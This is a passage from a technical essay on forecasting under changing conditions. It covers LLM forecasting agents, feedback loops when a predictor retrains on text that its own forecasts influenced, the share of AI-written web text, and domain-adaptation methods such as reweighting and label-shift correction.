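The sum runs over every answer the agent named, plus the correct one if the agent left it out. $p_o$ is the probability the agent gave to answer $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. A fully confident correct answer scores 1, a fully confident wrong answer scores −1, and giving no answer scores 0. An agent that gave 55% to the winner of the Super Bowl, and 25% and 10% to two other teams, would score 0.725.

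GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts from the poor start, and Qwen3.6 Plus barely improved. All five agents finished below zero, which is worse than submitting nothing, even though they had seen their negative scores as questions resolved. Scores on resolved questions were final, so no agent could undo its early losses. But the agents could have replaced every inherited forecast on the first day, and the stronger ones had finished above zero when they started from their own forecasts.

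All three models that the researchers tested without note-taking did worse than they did with it. But notes also led to overconfident mistakes, because agents reread their earlier explanations and took them as established fact. GPT 5.5 assigned a probability of at least one half to 27% of its wrong final answers.

### When more news makes a forecast worse

The gap between having news and using it also appears in simpler tests. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before each question's creation. Averaging their accuracy figures over the four models gives the following:

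| Category | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all six categories, accuracy was 64% without news and 62% with it. Each category has only 25 questions, so the differences between categories could easily be due to chance. The models' written reasoning is more informative, because it shows how a true and relevant report can lead to a worse forecast.

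One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no, citing precedent and the difficulty of putting such a policy in place. With news, it switched to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, and reports of record highs changed a correct no to a wrong yes. In a third case, about applications to an academic programme called MATS, the search misled the model by returning snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

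The models in these examples moved their forecasts too far. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters moved theirs too little. They collected 1,613 pairs of news items and questions from Metaculus, a site that publishes its users' combined forecasts. For each pair, they compared how a model's probability changed after it read the news item with how the users' combined forecast changed over the same period.

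The models' revisions were generally too small. The best model matched the direction of the users' revisions (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases, barely better than picking at random. When the models had to give only a direction, not a probability, the best result was 49%. Supplying every earlier news item as well as the latest one made the larger models worse.

The measurement probably exaggerates the failure. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, but any movement in the users' probabilities counted as a change, so a model could not match a shift from 60% to 62%. The users may also have responded to something other than the one headline the model read. But the scale doesn't explain why extra news made the larger models worse even when they only had to state a direction.

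### Missing, misused or wrong

A forecaster can score poorly because it lacked a fact, misused it, or relied on a relation that no longer holds, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes. In the committee bill example, the forecaster that missed the election result gave 75% when the true chance was 30%, and scored 0.41. One that read the result but revised only to 60% would score 0.30, almost the same as the 0.29 scored by the forecaster that had current information about who governed but used the pass rate from before the procedural change.

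The repairs differ, though. The forecaster that predicted 60% already has the article and needs to give it more weight, while the one with the old pass rate has used the article correctly and needs a new rate.

An engineer can tell some of these cases apart by changing what the forecaster reads. If adding an article moves the forecast from 75% to 30%, the fact was missing. If the article was already in the prompt, but asking again with only that article moves the forecast from 60% to 30%, the forecaster was misusing the article. Goel and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, although in the second the model could also search again. A fact can also be missing from what the model reads because the agent never found it in the archive, in which case a better search fixes the problem without newer text.

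Correcting a model's misuse of reports does not always require training on outcomes, since GPT 5.5 improved when researchers asked it about one question at a time. Training on resolved questions may also help, because it rewards a model for giving each report its proper weight.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a wrong relation. Even when GPT 5.5 answered each question afresh, its top answer was wrong for 69% of them. Some of those events were probably unpredictable, and the search may have missed useful articles. Some errors may also come from outdated expectations about how such events turn out, but measuring that would require groups of similar cases from different dates. The FutureSim questions are mostly about one-off events, and learning who became prime minister of Nepal does little to help predict who will win an election elsewhere. The agents' failure to recover is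 therefore better evidence that they revised their forecasts poorly than that any relation had changed.

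## When new text has been shaped by the predictor

Öncel and colleagues updated their models with web pages instead of scored forecasts. For small research models that nobody consults, this probably keeps a predictor's influence out of its training. But a predictor with many readers can affect what people write after its release. Journalists may report its forecasts. People may act on a forecast and so bring about or prevent an event, and journalists then describe the result. People may also publish or copy from text that the predictor wrote.

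### Forecasts in news and market prices

On 15 June 2026, USA Today published forecasts by Microsoft's Copilot for that day's four World Cup matches. Copilot picked a winner in each, and all four ended in draws, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Sports Journalists Asked Microsoft's Copilot to Predict World Cup Matches*. The forecasts changed the text about the matches but presumably had no effect on how the teams played.

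Other forecasts could affect the events they predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* printed two AI systems' estimates, 1% and 2.2%, of the chance that the US and China will sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. The essay's author, whose movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty, was dismayed but did not give up. The forecasts might lead less committed supporters to give up, which would make the treaty a little less likely.

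AI forecasts can also reach the news through prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, because writers quote the prices as probabilities. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* mentions a Council on Foreign Relations article that quoted market odds of 58% when President Trump was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. AI systems now trade in these markets. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes an agent that reads news about political contracts on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and compares its own estimate with the price. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that since September 2026 the brokerage Public has let customers' agents trade Kalshi contracts under rules the customer approves first.

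Whether such trades move prices depends on their size. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models $10,000 to trade with and judged the positions too small to affect prices. But a founder told Astral Codex Ten that their company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months and had already taken the easy profits. If so, its trades probably pushed prices toward its forecasts.

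People also now have more reason to act on AI forecasts. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that the best specialised AI systems score 68.8 on an accuracy index called ForecastBench, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The comparison is approximate because the two groups answered different questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that by September 2026 an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time.

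### How much new text is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected their estimates for AI detectors' errors. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector on English pages from the same archive. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked 186,507 newspaper articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) explains that the marketing firm Graphite used three detectors and looked only at newly published English articles.

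| Source | Text | Share that AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only web pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI-written) |
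| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |

The figures of 33% and 10% for English pages come from the same archive and partly from the same detector. They probably differ because Visokay and colleagues corrected for text that detectors miss and also counted lighter editing. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the overall share is growing by 8.1 percentage points a year.

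A forecaster mostly needs news, where AI use is less common. Russell and colleagues found it in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, and Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% on the web's most heavily linked sites.

These figures cover text from every AI system, so any one forecaster's share is smaller. They also leave out accurate reports, written by people, of events that a forecast helped to cause. Machine-written text can also describe events that no forecast influenced. For example, the detector gave weather the highest average likelihood of AI authorship of any newspaper topic, 27.7%, but weather forecasts don't change the weather.

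### Reading an article and training on it

A predictor can use the same article as context or as a training target. Let $w$ be the article's words, $x$ a question, $y$ its outcome and $\theta$ the model's parameters. A model that reads the article as context before forecasting gives the probability $p_\theta(y\mid x,w)$, and is not scored on how well it predicts the article's words.

Continued pretraining does score the model on them. Let $\theta_t$ be the deployed model and $D(\theta_t)$ the distribution of text that people and machines write while it is in use. The loss for the next model is

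$$L(\theta;\theta_t)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim D(\theta_t)}\Big[-\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big].$$

Each term treats the next word as the outcome of a small forecast. If the words report an event that the deployed model's forecast could have altered, training on them means training on an outcome the model could influence, even though nobody wrote a forecasting question.

The text already exists, so training changes $\theta$ while $\theta_t$ stays fixed. The loss therefore doesn't reward the new model for making future text easier to predict. As with the two hospital scores, that reward appears if a developer deploys several versions and keeps the one with the lowest loss on text written during its own deployment, $L(\theta;\theta)$.

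A forecast can produce headlines that confirm it. In an invented example, a forecaster publishes a weekly probability that petrol stations will run dry in each of many similar towns. Without any forecast, stations would run dry in 10% of the towns. Drivers who see a high number fill up early, so publishing a forecast $p$ raises the chance to $0.1+0.6p$. Local reporters accurately write either "Stations run dry" or "Supplies hold". The developer retrains the forecaster on these headlines, and the next forecast equals the share of towns with the headline "Stations run dry".

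Suppose the first forecast is 30%. Stations then run dry in 28% of towns, so the next forecast is 28%, the one after that is 26.8%, and the series settles at 25%. The forecast is then right, since a quarter of the towns do run out. But in 15 of every 100 towns, the shortage happens only because of the forecast.

Causing these shortages raised the model's loss. Its average loss per headline is 0.56 at 25%, while a correct forecast of 10% in a world without published forecasts would have a loss of 0.33. Retraining fitted the model to the headlines, which its own forecast had partly influenced.

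### Self-confirming predictions

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes the same problem for any system that predicts the next observation in a series. If people see the prediction, it is correct only if it is still the best estimate after they react to it. Armstrong describes such a system as trying to find a self-confirming prediction. In the fuel example, repeated retraining leads the system to a self-confirming prediction even without that aim.

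There may be several self-confirming predictions. The earlier bank-run example had three: 10%, 60% and 90%. If a developer kept retraining on reports of how often such banks failed, any first forecast below 60% would drift to 10%, and any above 60% would drift to 90%. An early error could therefore decide whether most of the banks survive. Armstrong warns that unless people understand the structure of the world very well, they have no idea where the self-confirming prediction might be.

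Armstrong instead proposes having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. It can learn this from occasions when someone erases the prediction unread. Comparing the two predictions also gives an estimate of the prediction's influence. In the fuel example, they would be 25% and 10%.

### Retraining on a mixture

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more reassuring result for a language model that a developer repeatedly retrains on real text mixed with the model's own output. Let $P_t$ be the model's next-word probabilities after $t$ rounds, $P^*$ those of the real text, and $\lambda$ the share of the training text that the latest model wrote. If each round fits its text perfectly, then

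$$P_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)P^*+\lambda P_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_t-P^*=\lambda^t\,(P_0-P^*).$$

Each round multiplies the remaining error by $\lambda$. If the model wrote all the AI text that Visokay and colleagues estimate, 24% of the total, about 6% of the initial error would remain after two rounds. If it wrote 90% of the text, 35% would remain after ten rounds. When the model trains only on its own output, the error does not shrink.

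The share of real text can also shrink over time, but not too fast. Hardt proves that the error vanishes if the shares of real text in each round add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. If the share instead halves every round, starting from 1/2, about 29% of the initial error never goes away.

Developers who keep all their old text make slower progress. If half of each round's new text is real, halving the error eventually takes about four times as many rounds. If a tenth is real, it takes about a thousand times as many.

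Hardt's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its model learns from unlimited data, so the result doesn't cover the loss of rare expressions that can occur when a model trains on finite samples of its own text. The paper also assumes that the real text does not depend on the model. The fuel headlines break this assumption. People wrote all of them and all are accurate, so $\lambda$ is zero, but the forecast still affected what the headlines report.

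A developer could not tell such influence from copying by looking at the headlines alone. Suppose instead that a quarter of towns run out regardless of the forecast. Independent reporters write 40% of the headlines, and machines write the rest to match the latest forecast. The share of "Stations run dry" headlines is then $0.4\times 0.25+0.6p$, which is again $0.1+0.6p$. The forecasts follow the same series and settle at 25%, but this time 25% is the chance that a town would run out without any forecast.

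Hardt also analyses predictors whose forecasts alter the outcome. If the size of the predictions is suitably restrained, retraining finds the direction of the part of the outcome the model does not influence, but not its level. In the fuel example, two groups of towns with uninfluenced chances of 10% and 4% would end up with forecasts of 25% and 10%. The forecaster ranks the groups correctly but overstates both uninfluenced chances by a factor of 2.5. That may be enough for ranking videos, but a probability forecast has to get the level right.

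If nothing else changes, three successive forecasts are enough to recover the uninfluenced chance. The fuel forecast fell from 30% to 28% and then to 26.8%. The second drop divided by the first is 0.6, which is the strength of the feedback. Subtracting 0.6 times the first forecast from the second gives $28-0.6\times 30=10$, so the uninfluenced chance is 10%. If this chance rises to 12% before the second retraining, however, the forecasts are 30%, 28% and 28.8%, the ratio is −0.4, and the same calculation gives 40%. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when conditions change over time, and changing conditions are the reason for updating a predictor.

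### Keeping the influence out

The simplest remedy is to train only on text written before the developer first deployed any version of the predictor. If a developer releases a version every six months and trains each one on text up to its release, the text will include the effects of earlier versions. A fixed early cutoff avoids this, but the model's knowledge becomes more out of date every year. Visokay and colleagues use a similar cutoff, taking web crawls from before 2022 as a baseline with almost no AI text.

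Provenance records, which document who or what wrote a text, would let a developer remove the model's own output. In the fuel example, they would solve the problem of copied headlines but remove nothing if the forecast had caused real shortages. Such records are also scarce. Russell and colleagues found that only seven of 200 newspaper articles flagged by a detector disclosed any use of AI, and 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on it.

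Detectors are an imperfect substitute. Visokay and colleagues tested one that caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English. Even a detector that recognises AI text may not identify which model wrote it. Developers could log their own model's published forecasts and search new text for them, which would catch direct quotations but miss many paraphrases.

Excluding the topics that the predictor comments on would also remove some reports of events it influenced. This could work for a narrow predictor such as the fuel forecaster, although the effects of a shortage might also appear in articles about prices or local politics. Choosing which topics to exclude is much harder for a general predictor. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast about the common cold, which took five minutes, and a service that cheap could comment on almost anything. The excluded topics are also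 the ones people ask for forecasts about, so the model would lack recent facts where they are most useful.

A developer can instead supply later text only as context and train only on text from before the first deployment. The model then has access to recent news without being trained to predict words it may have influenced. This approach loses whatever continued pretraining would have added, including practice with new names and topics. If the developer later trains on records of the model's forecasting sessions, they have to exclude the words of the supplied articles from the loss, or those words become training targets.

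The feedback still occurs when the predictor uses text as context. If a fuel forecaster with fixed parameters read each week's headlines and forecast the same share for the next week, its forecasts would also go from 30% to 28% and then to 25%. A model can also mistake a report of its own forecast for new evidence. Suppose a piece of evidence raises its estimate from 10% to 30%. If the model then reads an article or a market price that reflects this estimate and counts the same evidence again, its estimate will rise to 62%.

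## What can be learned about a changed relation without outcomes

A predictor's influence on outcomes would matter much less if a developer could relearn a changed relation without recent outcomes. The developer usually has old cases with their outcomes, new cases whose outcomes are still unknown, and new text. These are sometimes enough to relearn the relation, but only if something about it has stayed the same and the developer knows what.

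### Two worlds with the same evidence

Consider again the legislature under divided government. In one possible world, nothing else has changed, and a bill that clears committee still has a 30% chance of passing. In another, the legislature has quietly changed its procedure and the chance is 50%. Members introduce the same kinds of bills in both worlds, and journalists write the same articles, none of which reports how any recent bill fared. (An article that did would be supplying an outcome in words.)

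Any method of updating the predictor receives the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same forecast $p$. This forecast adds $(p-0.3)^2$ to the expected Brier score if the procedure is unchanged and $(p-0.5)^2$ if it has changed. These two amounts sum to at least 0.02, so every method adds at least 0.01 in one of the worlds. A forecast of 40% adds exactly 0.01 in both. Collecting more bills and articles doesn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

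A developer may think one world is more likely than the other. If they put the chance of an unreported change at 10%, they would forecast 32%, but the new data can't confirm or correct that 10%.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this argument for classifiers that answer with a set of possible labels, such as several diagnoses. Two worlds can share the same old cases and new inputs but require different sets. A method could always list every label, but that answer would be useless. Any method that includes the right label often enough in both worlds must give unnecessarily large sets in one of them, even with unlimited new inputs.

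Detecting a changed relation is subject to the same limit. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) used 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lender, to test four monitors that work without repayment records. They track the borrowers' characteristics, the model's scores and two measures of its confidence. The monitors responded to simulated changes in the borrowers' characteristics, but a simulated change in P(y|x) alone could not move any of them, because none uses outcomes. A consumer lender may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether borrowers repay, so such a change could go unnoticed for that long. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise states that without labels, a detector can find only drift that also changes the inputs.

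### What the impossibility theorems assume

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that receive old cases with yes-or-no outcomes and new inputs without outcomes. They considered three assumptions:

- The new inputs have a similar distribution to the old ones, by a measure that depends on which prediction rules the learner may use.
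- At least one of those rules makes few errors on both old and new cases.
- P(y|x) is the same for old and new cases.

Earlier work showed that similar inputs and a shared good rule are together sufficient for success. A later proof showed that an unchanged P(y|x) does not guarantee success, even when combined with either one of those assumptions. For any learner and any amount of data, some problem meets both assumptions in such a pair but gives the learner at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the new cases.

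Learning can fail even when the relation has not changed. In one construction, the old cases lie at odd-numbered points on a line and all have the outcome "no". The new cases lie at the even-numbered points in between, and their outcomes are either all "yes" or all "no". No input occurs in both sets, so P(y|x) is unchanged either way. The learner can't tell which possibility is true, and its error rates under the two add up to 100%.

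These theorems therefore concern inputs without a track record, like the grand coalition, not changed relations. They are worst-case results, so they rule out a guarantee, but a method may still work well on many real problems. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar counterexample for neural networks that learn to represent old and new inputs alike. Even when the representations match and the error on old cases is small, such a network can still fail on new cases.

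A changed relation can violate the assumption of a shared good rule. If most bills of some kind used to fail and most now pass, no single rule predicts both periods well. So the assumption limits how much the relation can have changed, but a developer can't check it without new outcomes.

### Reweighting old cases

When only the inputs have shifted, the old outcomes are still valid, and the developer can refit the predictor after giving each old case the weight

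$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Old cases that resemble today's then count for more. Let $\ell(x)$ be the predictor's expected loss on cases with input $x$. It depends on P(y|x), which has not changed, so

$$\sum_x P_{\text{old}}(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\,\ell(x).$$

The left side is the weighted loss on old cases, which the developer can estimate. The right side is the loss on new cases, which the developer wants to reduce.

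The bill predictor gave every bill a 75% chance because 90% of its training cases came from unified government. After the election, every new bill faces divided government. If the engineer has recorded who governed when each old bill came up, the weights are 0 for bills under unified government and 1/0.1 = 10 for the rest. Refitting with these weights gives the correct forecast of 30% without any new votes. The estimate is noisier, because only 100 of every 1,000 old bills still count. If the old data included no divided government, the weight would be undefined.

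Reweighting can't correct a predictor when the relation has changed, because it uses only old outcomes. After the change of procedure, the reweighted predictor would still give 30%. Reweighting does help when the only problem is a missing context variable that someone can add to the old and new cases.

Reweighting can also do harm. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, with numbers added here, old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is "yes" below 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. The learner must choose one cutoff and predict "yes" below it and "no" above it. Without weights, the best cutoff is 0.7, which is wrong only for the top tenth. All the new inputs fall above 0.9, so reweighting moves the cutoff to 1, and the learner predicts "yes" for every new case. The learner has the same data whether or not the relation has changed. If it is unchanged,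 reweighting reduces the error on new cases from 100% to zero. If outcomes above 0.9 have switched to "no", reweighting raises the error from zero to 100%.

### Recovering a new base rate

A predictor can be corrected for one kind of changed relation, called label shift, using inputs alone. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak. The disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more patients have it, so a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia. The outbreak changes P(y|x) because it raises the base rate, the overall share of positive cases, but it doesn't change P(x|y), the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome.

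Suppose that a classifier flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't, according to old cases with known diagnoses. This month it flags 38% of patients. If the new base rate is $\pi$, then

$$0.8\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.38,$$

which gives $\pi=0.28/0.7=0.4$. So 40% of the new patients have pneumonia, and nobody needed to diagnose any of them to find this out. Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes and prove that its estimates converge to the true rates as data accumulate. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased. In the two-class case, it only has to flag positives and negatives at different rates.

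The new base rate can then correct each forecast. If $p$ is the old forecast for a patient, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{\dfrac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,p}{\dfrac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,p+\dfrac{1-\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(1-p)}.$$

If the old base rate was 20%, the two ratios are 2 and 0.75, and a forecast of 50% becomes 73%. If the hospital knows only that the classifier flagged a patient, the patient's chance of pneumonia rises from 67% to 84%.

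Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, introduced an alternative that uses the probabilities instead of counting flags. It starts from the old base rate, corrects every forecast with the formula above, takes the average of the corrected forecasts as the new base rate, and repeats until the rate settles. They tried both methods on medical records for diabetes, with a classifier trained on half positive cases and tested where only 20% were positive. Counting flags put the new rate at 31.3%, and their method put it at 24.8%. Correcting the forecasts with their estimate raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% the true rate would have given.

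The correction goes wrong if P(x|y) has changed too. Suppose that a new strain of pneumonia is harder to see on an X-ray, so the classifier no longer flags 80% of positives. The hospital still observes only that it flags 38% of patients:

| Share of pneumonia cases the classifier now flags | Base rate implied by 38% flags | Chance of pneumonia with a flag | Chance of pneumonia without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
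| 95% | 33% | 82% | 3% |
| 80% | 40% | 84% | 13% |
| 60% | 56% | 88% | 36% |

If the classifier flagged only 60% of pneumonia cases but the hospital still assumed 80%, it would tell patients without a flag that their risk was 13% when it was really 36%. The increase in flags might also have nothing to do with pneumonia. If a new X-ray machine raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 27.5%, the classifier would flag 38% of patients even though the base rate was still 20%.

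Lipton and colleagues suggest partly checking the assumption by reweighting the old cases to the estimated base rate and comparing their inputs with the new ones. A clear mismatch means the assumption is wrong, but a match doesn't prove it right. In the legislature, members introduce the same kinds of bills after the change of procedure, so the inputs match perfectly. The method's estimate of the base rate stays at 30%, when the true rate is now 50%.

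The assumption is also easier to defend for diagnosis than for forecasting. As Lipton and colleagues note, it suits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A forecaster's inputs come before the outcome, so the outcome can't have caused them. P(x|y) might still be stable if the inputs and the outcome both depend on some earlier condition, such as a borrower's financial trouble, but a developer would need a reason to believe this.

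González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured how much the assumption matters by comparing six ways of estimating the share of positive Amazon reviews. When only that share changed, the iterative method of Saerens and colleagues did best overall, with average errors of no more than 5 percentage points. But when they trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, with half the reviews positive in both, the iterative method's average error was 20 points. Averaging the classifier's uncorrected forecasts was off by 6.5 points.

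Newer methods still assume that something stays fixed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) assumes that P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for a given outcome, does not change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the base rate to change differently in different groups of cases, but assumes that within each group, the distribution of the remaining inputs for a given outcome does not change.

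### When text states the new relation

If a health agency has published the base rate, a developer may not need to estimate it, since the same correction formula works with the published figure. Text can also describe a new rule, but the predictor then has to turn that description into a probability.

Updating for a changed relation without new outcomes is simplest when a new rule only redefines the outcome. González and colleagues count a new threshold for what is "positive" as a changed relation. In their data, 58.2% of book reviews gave five stars and 16.0% gave four. If "positive" means at least four stars, 74.2% of the reviews are positive. If the company announces that only five stars will count, the share falls to 58.2%. Because the old records contain the number of stars, an engineer can relabel them under the new definition and retrain without waiting for new reviews. If the records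 contained only "positive" or "negative", the engineer would know from the announcement that the share had fallen, but not by how much.

The same approach can work for the legislature. Suppose that a leaked memo describes the new procedure: a bill now needs a simple majority instead of three fifths of the votes. Let $m$ be the share of members who vote for the bill. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(y=1\mid x)=\sum_m P(y=1\mid m,\text{new rule})\,P(m\mid x).$$

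The memo supplies the first factor, which is 1 when $m$ is above one half and 0 otherwise. The predictor must already know the second, which is how much support such bills attract. If 30% of past bills under divided government won at least three fifths of the votes, and another 20% won a smaller majority, the new chance of passage is 50%.

That calculation assumes members vote as before. Some may have supported a bill only because they expected it to fail, and may now oppose it. If a quarter of the bills with smaller majorities lost those majorities for this reason, the chance would be 45%. The memo has no information about such reactions, although a language model's training data might describe similar reforms elsewhere.

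A predictor may also need to know how many people will follow a rule. Suppose a new protocol tells doctors to prescribe the heart drug that cuts readmissions from 40% to 25%. If only 60% of patients take it, and they have the same underlying risk as the others, the readmission rate will be 31%. A forecaster who assumed everyone took it would predict 25%.

An expert may skip these steps and report the new probability directly. The predictor then mainly has to judge how reliable the expert is and whether the figure applies to its own cases. But the expert may well have learned the figure from recent outcomes, as the drug trial's researchers did, in which case it matters whether the predictor influenced those outcomes.

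### Evidence that arrives before the outcome

Evidence that a forecast is wrong often appears before the event is decided. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Milkyway that forecasts the same open question on several days. Each time, it records its forecast, reasons, sources and remaining doubts in a fixed format. From the second forecast on, an editing step compares these records and writes short instructions for later forecasts about what to track, where to look for evidence and when to stay unsure. The instructions must not contain predicted answers or facts about the event, and the model's parameters never change.

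Milkyway, using GPT-5.4 as its model, scored 69.05 out of 100 on 216 questions from the live FutureWorld environment in May 2026, and the best rival agent scored 66.27. On FutureX, another live benchmark, Milkyway scored 60.85 and the best rival scored 57.55. The agents differed in many ways, so Wei and colleagues also compared Milkyway with a version that had the same tools and schedule but kept nothing between visits. The table shows each version's score four days and one day before the questions resolved.

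| Model and resolution date | Questions | Nothing kept between visits | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | 49.6 → 50.4 | 44.0 → 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | 53.0 → 60.8 | 50.0 → 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | 56.5 → 60.2 | 55.5 → 68.5 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | 60.5 → 65.0 | 55.0 → 70.5 |

The version with instructions improved by 9 to 13 points more than the version without them. However, it also started lower in all four comparisons, before it had any instructions, and this can only be chance. It finished 5.5 to 8.3 points ahead, but chance differences can be larger than that. Four runs of the version without instructions, on the same day and with the same evidence available, had scores ranging from 32.5 to 54.4. The version with instructions finished ahead in all four comparisons, but three of them use the same 28 questions, so this is weak evidence that the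 instructions help.

One question was about a figure for migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, which turned out to be 4.48. Milkyway first used the wrong statistic and answered 35.20. Its next three forecasts were 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24, while the version without instructions ended at 27.18. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to an instruction to look up the right measure. But the big correction, to 5.46, came on the second visit, before any instruction could have taken effect, so the instructions can at most have kept the later forecasts near that value.

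The mistake in this example was in finding evidence. Early evidence can also reveal a changed relation, provided that the predictor knows how the evidence relates to the outcome. Suppose that a third of bills under divided government used to get a date for a final vote. Of those, 80% passed, compared with 5% of the others, whose supporters had to force a vote. This gives the familiar pass rate of 30%. After the change of procedure, 60% of bills get a date, and the forecaster can calculate

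$$0.6\times 0.8+0.4\times 0.05=0.5$$

before any of the new bills comes to a vote.

This assumes that a date still predicts passage as well as it used to. If the new procedure gives more bills a date regardless of their support, the pass rate may still be 30%, in which case the forecaster will have replaced a correct forecast with a wrong one. A published forecast can also influence early evidence, for example if leaders schedule bills because forecasters expect them to pass.

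### Changes that leave no trace

None of these methods works when two different relations fit everything observable before the outcome and nothing already known decides between them. Suppose the legislature's unreported change affects only how officials count absent members in the final vote. Members introduce the same bills, a third of the bills still get a date, and no document mentions the change. Reweighting old bills, estimating the base rate from the inputs, and counting the dates all give a forecast of 30%. The true chance is 50%, which a forecaster can learn only from the results of the votes.

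## How much of real decay comes from changed relations

When a deployed predictor becomes less accurate, its developer needs to know how much of the drop comes from a changed relation, because that part is the most likely to require recent outcomes to fix. On American census data, changed relations explain most of the drop when a predictor trained in one state is used in another. There is much less evidence about predictors used in the same place over time, and some of it suggests that changed relations don't explain most of the drop.

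### Splitting a rise in errors

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a method called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. It compares old cases, from the distribution $P$ on which the predictor was trained, with new cases, from a distribution $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the predictor's average loss on old cases with input $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss on new cases with the same input. If the relation between input and outcome has not changed, the two are equal.

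They can only be compared for inputs that occur in both sets. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of an input among old and new cases, its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital predicts which patients will be readmitted and that its patients have become older:

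| | Under 75 | 75 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of old cases | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of new cases | 20% | 80% | |
| Share in the shared mix | 50% | 50% | |
| Error rate on old cases | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Error rate on new cases | 10% | 30% | 26% |

With the old error rates, moving from the old mix of patients to the shared mix raises the average error from 12% to 15%. This is input shift, because older patients were always harder to predict. Keeping the shared mix and switching to the new error rates raises it from 15% to 20%, which is the effect of the changed relation. Moving from the shared mix to the new one raises it from 20% to 26%. This is input shift again, toward patients who were rare in the old data. In general,

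$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big).$$

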